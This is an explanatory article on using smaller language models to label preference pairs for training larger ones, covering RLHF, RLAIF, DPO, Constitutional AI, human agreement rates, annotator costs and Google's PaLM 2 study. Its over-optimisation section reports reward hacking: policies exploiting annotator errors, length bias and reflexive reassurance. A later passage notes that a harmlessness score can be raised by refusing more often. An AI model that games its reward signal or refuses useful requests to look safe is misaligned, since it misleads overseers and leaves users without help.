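# Smaller language models as preference annotators for training larger ones

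## How one language model labels preferences for another

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Most developers then train the model further on judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Human raters supplied these judgements at first, but since 2022 a growing share has come from other language models. In *Lecture 7*, part of a 2026 course on this kind of training, Lambert describes such AI feedback as having become the default, although the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset.

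The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and the model that supplies the judgements is the annotator. The annotator can be larger than the policy, the same size or smaller. Size means the number of parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Larger models are usually more capable and cost more per word. A smaller annotator is therefore usually judging the work of a more capable model. How much this harms the policy, if at all, depends on how training uses the judgements.

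### Why training uses comparisons

A pretrained language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. But the text the model learned from contains bad answers as well as good ones, and predicting that text well does not separate the good from the bad. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers.

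One remedy is to have people write good answers and train on those. This is slow and expensive, and a model that imitates its demonstrators has trouble surpassing them. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that feedback on finished work is much easier to give, and the person giving it need not be especially good at the task. Many people who could not write a decent obituary can pick the better of two. The case for small annotators depends heavily on this asymmetry, because it allows a model to recognise a better response that it could not have written. The asymmetry is smaller for some tasks, such as checking a long mathematical argument, where finding the flaw can take as much skill as writing the argument.

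Comparisons also have an advantage over marks out of ten, because two raters who use the scale differently, so that one's 7 is the other's 5, may still agree on which response is better. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern form of the idea to 2011, when two research groups independently proposed inferring an agent's goal from pairwise preferences instead of numerical rewards.

### From a preference pair to a score

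The unit of data is the preference pair: a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred. To train on it, a developer has to turn the mark into a number that an algorithm can raise or lower. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a rater preferring response 1 to response 2 is

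$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 differ by 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is 0.69, so raters should pick the first response about 69 times in 100. Adding 100 to both scores would not change this probability, so only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is meaningful.

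Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so the developer trains a reward model to estimate them. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer on top, the score head, which outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. For each preference pair the developer computes a loss, a measure of how badly the reward model predicted the mark:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

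Suppose the reward model gives the two responses scores of 1.2 and 0.4. If the annotator marked the first as better, the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37. If the annotator marked the second, the reward model gave that outcome a probability of only 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs, which widens the gap between the scores in the first case and shrinks or reverses it in the second.

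The calculation is the same whether a person or a model supplies the preference label. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the labels and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does. The two differ less than their names suggest, because even in RLHF the policy receives its scores from a reward model, and human judgement reaches it only through that model.

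### From a score to a change in the policy

In the reinforcement learning step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left to itself this process would chase the score wherever it led, so the standard objective contains a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left( \pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \right)$$

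Here $\pi$ is the policy, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a response that the policy wrote to it. The first term is the average score. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the copy's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In practice the algorithm subtracts the penalty from each response's score. Suppose a response scores 1.2 and the policy is now 20 times as likely to write it as the reference model is. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 and the adjusted score is 0.9. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy to the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing into a few high-scoring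 answers.

This procedure keeps several models in memory and has to generate new text throughout training. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from a known result. For any given score function, the policy that maximises the objective above is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Turned round, the same equation expresses the score through the policy:

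$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\, \log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the policy, the reference model and the preference pairs:

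$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta\,[\, g(y_w) - g(y_l) \,] \big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The preferred response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. For each response, $g$ measures on a logarithmic scale how much more or less probable it has become since training began. At the start, $g$ is zero for both responses and the loss is 0.69 (unrelated to the identical probability above). If training raises $g(y_w)$ to 2 and lowers $g(y_l)$ to −1, the difference is 3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that becomes 0.3, and the loss falls to 0.55. Each update makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, with the strongest effect on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. A mistaken label reverses the direction of the update. In both methods, the annotator provides very little information per pair, often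 only which of two responses is better, and the policy does not learn to imitate the annotator's own writing.

### Constitutional AI

RLAIF began with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a project at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers wanted to train an assistant to avoid harm without being evasive, and to do so without human labels of what is harmful. In place of those labels, they wrote 16 short principles, including an instruction for the annotator to prefer whatever "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say.

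Bai and colleagues first had a helpful model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then trained a second model on the rewritten versions. This second model wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. The annotator, a pretrained language model, received the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and the two responses as options (A) and (B), in a text ending with "The answer is:". Bai and colleagues took the probabilities it gave to (A) and (B) as the next words and rescaled them to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, for instance, become 0.75 and 0.25. They mixed these labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and then followed ordinary RLHF. The models had up to 52 billion parameters, and the aim was to do without human labels rather than to find a less expensive annotator.

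Bai and colleagues kept the labels as fractions, so a label of 0.75 records how strongly the annotator preferred option (A). These "soft" labels worked much better than "hard" labels, which record only the winner. But when the annotator reasoned in writing before answering, it usually committed to one option. This pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the resulting policies gave more extreme responses. Forcing those labels into the range from 0.4 to 0.6, which discarded most of the annotator's apparent certainty, improved the policies' behaviour.

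### Building an annotation pipeline

Later pipelines keep this general structure but vary almost every part of it. Bai and colleagues used a prompted annotator, a general model that receives its instructions in its input text. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, did the same with a prompt that contained a task description, sometimes a few solved examples, and the pair to label. A prompted annotator needs no preference data of its own, but it must be capable enough to follow the instructions. Lambert writes that two models from 2023, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, were not yet reliable enough to supervise other models.

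The alternative is to train the annotator further, or fine-tune it, on pairs that humans have already labelled. Tao and Li (2024) did this in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, using an annotator with 125 million parameters to label pairs for policies with 1.3 to 13 billion. Fine-tuning partly compensates for a small model's weaker general ability, but it requires human labels, and the annotator then reproduces those particular raters' preferences.

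A developer can also choose how to extract the verdict. Reading token probabilities, as in Constitutional AI, takes little compute, since the annotator has to produce only one token, and it gives a soft label. A score head gives each response its own number, and the two numbers are compared by subtraction. Tao and Li used a variant: they trained their annotator with DPO, scored each response by how much more probable that training had made it, and marked the response with the higher score as preferred. The annotator can also write out its reasoning before the verdict, which generally brought the labels closer to human preferences when Lee and colleagues tried it. Written reasoning is slower, because the annotator may generate hundreds of tokens for one label. Lee and colleagues combined it with token probabilities by appending the reasoning to the prompt and then reading off the probabilities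 of "1" and "2" as the answer.

An annotator that sees both responses at once can compare them directly, which helps when they are close. But showing them together also introduces position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. Lee and colleagues found this bias to be especially common in smaller annotators. They correct for it by showing the annotator every pair twice, with the order swapped, and averaging the results. For example, if response A gets a probability of 0.7 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.55, a slight preference for A. Using only the first order would have shown a clear preference for A, while using only the second would have shown a preference for B.

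The averaged label then serves as a soft target for training the reward model. A label of 0.55 moves the two scores towards a gap of about 0.2, where the Bradley-Terry formula gives 0.55, whereas a hard label for A would keep pushing them apart. Averaging over both orders doubles the number of queries, and it doesn't help when the annotator's preference depends only on order. If an annotator gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first, the average is 0.5, which carries no information about which response is better. A small annotator with a strong order bias may therefore produce far fewer informative labels than the size of its dataset suggests. Scoring each response separately avoids this bias, but two good responses can then easily get nearly the same score.

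In the classic arrangement, the annotator labels a fixed set of pairs once, before the policy's training starts. The developer can inspect and clean the labels, and reuse them for the next policy. But after enough training, the policy writes responses unlike any in the set, and the reward model has to score kinds of text it wasn't trained on. Lee and colleagues call this problem staleness. The developer can periodically collect new pairs and train a new reward model, which takes time, or query the annotator on the policy's newest responses during training, as Lee and colleagues did in one of their experiments. An annotator used this way, as a judge, does not go stale in the same way, but training has to wait while it processes every new response.

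The pairs can come from the policy or from elsewhere. Bai and colleagues used the same model to write the pairs and as the starting point for reinforcement learning. They suspected that this helped because the reward model was trained on the sort of responses it would later score. Pairs from other models are easier to get. Tao and Li suggest sending the same prompt to several models, and public collections of pairs exist. DPO assumes that the reference model could plausibly have written both responses, so using pairs from other models creates a mismatch. Rafailov and colleagues reduce this mismatch by first training the reference model on the preferred responses in the collection.

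### Over-optimisation

The annotator's scores only approximate quality, and a policy trained to raise them tends to exploit their errors. Over-optimisation is training that raises the annotator's score while real quality stalls or falls. It is also called reward hacking, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe as exploiting loopholes in the reward to get high scores from undesired behaviour. Constitutional AI reports an early and fairly mild example. Policies that Bai and colleagues trained for too long became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or told users in most answers that they were valid, valued and cared for. Adding that reassurance probably did make a response look less harmful, so the policies learned to add it to nearly every answer.

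The kind of error an annotator makes matters more than the number of errors. Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early debates that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Random errors tend to cancel out when a reward model learns from a hundred thousand pairs, but a consistent bias does not. If the annotator favours longer answers, for example, the reward model learns to treat length as part of quality, and the policy then exploits this. An annotator that agrees with humans on many pairs can still provide a poor training signal if its disagreements all share the same bias.

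Detecting over-optimisation requires a measure of quality separate from the annotator. Human evaluation is the obvious choice, but it is expensive. Many experiments instead use a gold evaluator, often a larger reward model, and treat its scores as true quality. Tao and Li did this, with GPT-4 as an additional check. A gold evaluator can miss the same flaws as the annotator, in which case both scores rise and the over-optimisation goes undetected.

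### Reasons to choose a smaller annotator

Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs between $1 and $10 or more per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. For 100,000 pairs, that is at least $100,000 against less than $1,000. But GPT-4o is not a small model, so these figures support AI labels in general rather than small annotators in particular. Lee and colleagues observe that even a very large annotator need not be prohibitively expensive if it labels the data only once, in advance. A small annotator saves more money when it serves as a live judge during training, or when a team relabels its data for every new experiment. It also saves more time in these cases, and Tao and Li argue for small annotators partly because they allow faster rounds of development.

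Privacy can also favour a small annotator, because an organisation that runs one on its own machines does not have to send its prompts and responses to another company. For medical or legal text, this may be the deciding factor. Lambert argues that the best general models are already so well trained for judging that a team rarely needs its own judge, unless its task involves private data that is not on the public internet.

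Besides saving money, small annotators can help researchers prepare for a time when people have to oversee models more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed to investigate that situation in advance by letting a small model stand in for the human. As an example of the problem, they describe an assistant that produces a million lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably check for safety or for faithfulness to the request. A stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels might learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues were hopeful because the stronger model already has much of the relevant knowledge from its initial training, so the weak labels only have to bring that knowledge out.

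"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" defines the performance gap recovered (PGR) to measure how well a strong model learns from a weak model's labels. PGR uses three results on the same test: the weak supervisor's, the strong model's after training on the weak supervisor's labels, and the same strong model's after training on correct labels, which serves as the ceiling.

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

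If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the strong model reaches 70% on weak labels, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it reached the ceiling. Because PGR is a ratio, small changes in the strong model's score can shift it a lot when the supervisor and ceiling are close together. A gain of one percentage point raises the PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.5 when the gap is two points.

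## Agreement and cost: human raters compared with model annotators

Calculating the performance gap recovered requires correct labels, which nobody has for preferences. Human judgement is the closest substitute, but two people given the same pair of responses often choose differently. A model annotator's rate of agreement with people is therefore judged against the rate at which people agree with each other. Matching human choices on 70% of pairs would be a poor result if people agreed with each other on 95%, but a good one if they agreed on 72%.

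### How often people agree

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model with 774 million parameters on the choices of hired raters. Each rater saw four continuations or four summaries of a text and picked the best, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. Two of the researchers later labelled a sample of 100 questions. On questions about which continuation was happiest, the two researchers agreed with each other 62% of the time, and the hired raters agreed with one another 38% of the time. On questions about summaries of Reddit posts, the figures were 61% and 46%.

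The study gives two sets of figures for agreement between a researcher and a hired rater. The main text reports 38% for continuations and 46% for summaries, and Kaufmann and colleagues repeat these numbers in their survey. The appendix reports those numbers for pairs of hired raters, as above, and gives 44% and 38% for a researcher paired with a rater. The appendix is probably right, since it lists every combination with its margin of error. In both versions, raters and researchers disagreed more than half the time.

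A year later, several of the same researchers trained and supervised their raters much more closely. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020), they gave new raters paid training, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the lowest performers. Raters now compared two summaries, so random choices would agree 50% of the time. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The margins overlap, so this does not show that the raters were better judges than the researchers.

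The agreement rate also depended heavily on the summaries being compared. It fell to about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and rose to about 85% when the most proficient raters compared an ordinary model's summary with one written by a person. Researchers who discussed their comparisons with each other reached about 95%.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports similar agreement across a much broader range of tasks. The raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without a screening test, reached 77.3%.

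Results with different numbers of options are easier to compare after a correction for chance. If $a$ is the observed agreement and $c$ is the agreement expected from guessing, the corrected value is

$$\frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Who agreed with whom | Options | Chance | Agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: researchers with each other | 4 | 25% | 61–62% | 0.48–0.49 |
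| Ziegler and colleagues: raters with each other | 4 | 25% | 38–46% | 0.17–0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researchers with each other | 2 | 50% | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: raters with researchers | 2 | 50% | 77% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: raters with each other, training data | 2 | 50% | 72% | 0.44 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions*: training raters with each other | 2 | 50% | 72.6% | 0.45 |

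After the correction, agreement among researchers was about the same in the 2019 and 2020 studies, although the uncorrected rates were 61% and 73%. The hired raters improved a great deal between the two studies, but the material also changed, so training and supervision may not account for all of the improvement.

Some disagreement would remain after any amount of training, because in some pairs neither response is better. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives the example of two summaries of a post about a road trip, each of which received 11 votes. On such a pair, an annotator can agree with only half of the raters, whichever response it chooses.

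### What an agreement rate leaves out

Suppose one response in every pair really is better, and two raters each identify it 80% of the time, making their mistakes independently. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Because there are only two options, they also agree when both are wrong, so they agree on 68% of pairs, which is lower than either rater's 80% accuracy. An annotator that never made a mistake would agree with each of them only 80% of the time.

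More generally, if one rater is right with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

This formula provides a check on whether human disagreement behaves like random error. The 72% agreement among Stiennon and colleagues' raters corresponds to each rater being right about 83% of the time. The majority vote of three such raters would be right about 92% of the time, and would agree with a researcher as accurate as one rater on about 78% of pairs. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three votes, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%, close to the prediction. Much of the disagreement therefore appears to be random error, which majority voting reduces.

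They also found that removing less confident labels, or raters with poorer agreement, did not make their reward models more accurate. For the same money, they usually preferred to label many pairs once rather than fewer pairs several times.

The calculation cannot detect mistakes that raters and researchers share. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time will agree on every pair if they make exactly the same mistakes, but on only 60% if their mistakes never coincide. An annotator trained to imitate a group of people may agree with them closely because it has learned their errors.

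### When a model can stand in for a rater

Comparing a model with the average human rate is also statistically crude. Researchers usually count how often the model matches the majority label, but there is no established threshold for how often is enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a procedure that gives a yes or no answer. It requires at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 examples.

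The procedure leaves out one human at a time and measures whether the model or the omitted person better matches the remaining humans. Suppose the model and the first two experts choose response A, while the third expert chooses response B. When the third expert is left out, the model matches both remaining experts and the third expert matches neither, so the model wins. When the first expert is left out, the model and that expert each match one of the remaining two, and the tie counts in favour of both.

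Over all examples, this gives two proportions for each human $j$: $\rho_j^f$, how often the model did at least as well as the human, and $\rho_j^h$, how often the human did at least as well as the model. The model beats that human if a statistical test supports

$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ accounts for the lower cost of model labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, whose labels cost the most. The model passes if it beats at least half of the human annotators after a correction for multiple tests.

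The study covered six models from 2024 and ten datasets, with several ways of prompting. At least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot conversations in which experts compare two models' answers. MT-Bench is also the dataset that most resembles preference annotation for training. Experts could choose either conversation or a tie, and pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time. Their agreement corrected for chance was 0.49, in line with the earlier human figures.

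GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of the MT-Bench items, the two Gemini 1.5 models on 62% and GPT-4o-mini on 60%. Llama 3.1 and Mistral, open models with about 7 billion parameters each, reached 54% and 52%. Both scored clearly above the one-third expected from guessing but well below GPT-4o.

The failure on MT-Bench is weak evidence that models are worse than experts, because each expert labelled only about 82 items and disagreement among the humans makes the test harder to pass. On 77% of items, GPT-4o did at least as well as the expert who was left out.

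On other tasks, larger models had a smaller advantage or none. In identifying the sentiment of restaurant reviews, Llama matched the majority on 87% of items and GPT-4o on 90%. GPT-4o-mini beat 92% of the human raters at scoring the quality of prompts, while GPT-4o beat 69%. Including four solved examples in the prompt helped most models, but written reasoning lowered performance in 45% of cases, a less favourable result than Lee and colleagues had found for preference labels. A single score for a model can hide differences between criteria. On images of skin lesions, for example, all the models that could process them passed the test for colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

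*AltRA-Test* (2026) is a newer version of the test that does not require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks that agreement within the mixed panel is not meaningfully lower than among humans alone. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in about half of the real setups, and the outcome depended mainly on the task. A developer therefore has to test a small annotator on a particular dataset to know whether it is good enough for that dataset.

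### Random errors and systematic ones

Suppose the better response should always win, but an annotator picks the worse one in a random quarter of pairs. A reward model trained on these labels learns a score gap of about 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% chance that the better response wins under the Bradley-Terry formula. The gap is smaller than it would be with clean labels, but the better response still gets the higher score, and more data makes the estimate more precise.

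The second annotator errs only by choosing the longer response. Training on more of its labels just reinforces the reward model's bias toward longer responses. Developers can check for this fairly easily by comparing how often the annotator and human raters choose the longer response on the same pairs.

An annotator may also favour responses from its own model family, or from a "student" model trained on its outputs, because their phrasing resembles its own. This matters most when the two responses in a pair come from different models. If the same policy wrote both, the annotator may still prefer the one closer to its own style, and training may then gradually move the policy towards that style. Taking both responses from one policy does not protect against length bias in the same way, since they often differ in length.

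Human raters make systematic errors too. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarising policies that learned to copy whole sentences from the original text, and raters preferred these summaries even to ones written by people. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and they suspected that some raters were checking for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy. They also warned against evaluating a policy with the same raters who had trained it, since the policy might score highly only because it had learned to exploit those raters' habits.

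### Judging research proposals

Models compare less well with human raters where even experts find quality hard to judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores.

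Before discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of the others 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements in which a researcher had strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time. This estimate combines scores that different people gave to the two proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

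The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the label on 60% of the pairs. It scored 48% with little reasoning, and was the only model tested that improved consistently when allowed to reason for longer. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance. The gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate is much clearer. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agent tasks, so general progress in the models had not carried over to this kind of judgement.

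Some of the failures were systematic. Swapping the order of the proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, the model was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, which bad luck alone would rarely produce. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs. Own-family bias could not have affected the choices, because one model wrote all the proposals.

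Humans reached 77% on pairs that the researchers chose for their clarity. On unfiltered pairs of proposals, experts judging alone did little better than the models. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals before the discussion, or six minutes each.

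### What the labels cost

Good human labels in such a field are expensive. The schedule that Baig and colleagues describe implies about 90 hours of researchers' time for scoring and discussion, or nearly an hour for each pair in the final test. Ordinary preference labels cost far less, which Lambert estimates at $1 to $10 or more each.

The price of a label depends on the model's size and how much it writes. In September 2026, GPT‑6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 were both listed at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). Suppose a prompt and its two responses total 2,000 tokens, and the annotator sees each pair in both orders. Reading then costs 4 cents per pair. If the annotator also writes 500 tokens of reasoning each time, the cost rises to 9 cents, and with 5,000 tokens it is 54 cents.

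The cost of running a small model on rented hardware can be roughly estimated from the number of operations it performs, which is about two per parameter for each token it reads. The last two rows of the table assume a processor that sustains 200 trillion operations per second and rents for $3 an hour.

| Annotator, for 100,000 pairs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Human raters, one label per pair | $100,000 to $1 million or more |
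| Frontier model, 5,000 tokens of reasoning per query | $54,000 |
| Frontier model, 500 tokens of reasoning per query | $9,000 |
| Frontier model, verdict only | $4,000 |
| Model with 8 billion parameters, verdict only | $27 |
| Model with 1 billion parameters, verdict only | $3 |

The cost figures for small models leave out engineers' time and idle hardware, which would probably cost more than the computing. For a single dataset, saving $4,000 may not justify even a modest loss of label quality. Long reasoning changes the comparison, since a frontier model that writes 5,000 tokens per query costs about half as much as the cheapest human labels.

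Repeated use also favors smaller models. Stiennon and colleagues trained each policy on a million of its own responses. If a frontier model had to process 1,000 tokens to score each one, the input alone would cost $10,000 per training run. At the rates assumed above, a model with 8 billion parameters would process the same input for about $67. This would take 22 hours on one processor, or less on several, and no group of human raters could keep up with training at that pace.

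Consistency is harder to compare. Human raters' standards can shift over months of work, so Stiennon and colleagues included the same kind of comparison in most batches to check for this and found little drift. A model with fixed parameters is not subject to drift or fatigue, but it can repeat the same mistake throughout a dataset, and changing the order of the responses may change which one it selects.

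A group of raters also brings more than one point of view. Among the 21 raters who answered Stiennon and colleagues' survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and their ages ranged from the twenties to the fifties. Using a single annotator for every pair removes this variety. A high score on the alternative annotator test doesn't show that an annotator represents minority views, because the majority's label always scores best. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for subjective tasks where minority opinions matter. Soft labels, such as 0.5 for the road-trip summaries, can preserve some of the disagreement if the annotator's probabilities reflect how people actually split.

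A developer can also ask human raters why they made a choice, correct their misunderstandings and hold them responsible for careless work. A model can write a justification, which is sometimes revealing. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' earlier preferences, the justifications often relied on which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. The developer remains responsible for noticing such shortcuts before training on the labels.

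## Google's comparison of three annotator sizes

The Constitutional AI project mixed AI labels with human ones, so it could not show how a policy trained on AI labels alone compares with one trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues released the first controlled comparison in 2023. Its models, from Google's PaLM 2 family, are now several generations old, but the study is still relevant here because it also varied the size of the annotator while keeping the policy the same.

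The study used three sizes of PaLM 2: Large (L), Small (S) and Extra-Small (XS). Google did not publish their parameter counts, so the order of the sizes is known but not the ratios. Every policy and every reward model started from PaLM 2 XS. Google DeepMind's slides from the conference list L and XS as the annotators for training. Lee and colleagues measured how often S agreed with people, but reported no policy trained on its labels. The smallest annotator in the study was the same size as the policy.

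### How the labels were made

The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a conversation and giving harmless ones. Lee and colleagues used 92,000 pairs from Stiennon and colleagues' project for summaries, and more than 40,000 pairs from Anthropic for each conversation task. All the pairs already had human labels. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on those labels and another on the annotator's labels for the same pairs, then trained a policy with each. They compared both policies with the baseline, the model both had started from.

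For summaries, the annotator's prompt began with definitions of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much like the instructions for a human rater. The annotator wrote an explanation before choosing between two summaries. Each label came from the token probabilities for that choice, averaged over both orders of the summaries.

More elaborate prompting could make the labels worse. Adding eight solved examples to the prompt lowered L's agreement with human raters from 77.4% to 69.8%, a larger drop than switching from L to S caused. Sampling 16 explanations and averaging the resulting preferences also lowered agreement, from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%.

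### Human labels against AI labels

Human evaluators ranked responses from the finished policies without knowing the reward model's scores. For harmlessness, they rated each response separately because many pairs were equally safe.

| Source of the training signal | Summaries: preferred to baseline | Same, corrected for length | Helpfulness: preferred to baseline | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
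| None (baseline) | – | – | – | 64% |
| Human labels (RLHF) | 73% | 61% | 64% | 76% |
| L annotator (RLAIF) | 71% | 59% | 63% | 88% |
| XS annotator (RLAIF) | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| XS annotator, scoring directly | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |

In direct comparisons between RLAIF with the L annotator and RLHF, evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful answers 52% of the time. Neither result differs significantly from an even split. The RLAIF policy did better on harmlessness, but the harmless rate doesn't measure usefulness, so a policy can raise it by refusing more often.

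Length explains much of the gain on summaries. The RLAIF and RLHF policies wrote summaries averaging 164 and 161 characters, while the baseline's averaged 132. Lee and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate which summaries evaluators would have preferred at equal length. This cut RLAIF's win rate over the baseline from 71% to 59%. The correction is approximate, but it affected the results from human and AI labels about equally.

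Sharma et al. (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, raise another objection to results of this kind. Developers often train the policy on example answers from one model, then use a stronger model as the annotator. Sharma et al. found that simply training on GPT-4's answers outperformed existing pipelines that used AI feedback. Lee and colleagues did not train a policy on summaries written by PaLM 2 L, which might have worked as well as using L's labels. The objection is weaker for the XS annotator, which was no larger than the policy.

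Lee and colleagues also estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones. Their prompts averaged 830 tokens and the explanations 61. At GPT-4's 2023 prices of $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written, labelling a pair in both orders cost about 6 cents. Google's labelling service charged about 11 cents per 50 words, or 67 cents for a post and two summaries totalling 304 words. The estimate leaves out the cost of training raters and setting up the annotator, and it uses GPT-4's prices although PaLM 2 L did the labelling. Model prices have since fallen, and at the April 2026 rates that Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) give in *Reliability without Validity*, reading the same prompt twice costs 0.4 cents with GPT-5.4 and 0.03 cents with Qwen 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

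### Agreement and position bias by size

When judging summaries, smaller annotators agreed with people less often, and their choices depended more on the order of the responses. This table uses the same correction for chance that was applied to human raters earlier.

| Annotator | Agreement with people | Corrected for chance | Chose the same position in both orders | Usual choice in those cases |
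|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 0.56 | 18% | First (94%) |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 0.48 | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 0.25 | 56% | Second (99%) |

Lee and colleagues compared L's 78% with an estimated 73–77% agreement among humans. But they had kept only pairs on which the human rater was highly confident, which are probably easier, so the comparison favours L. This selection does not affect the ranking of the three sizes, since all three labelled the same kind of pair.

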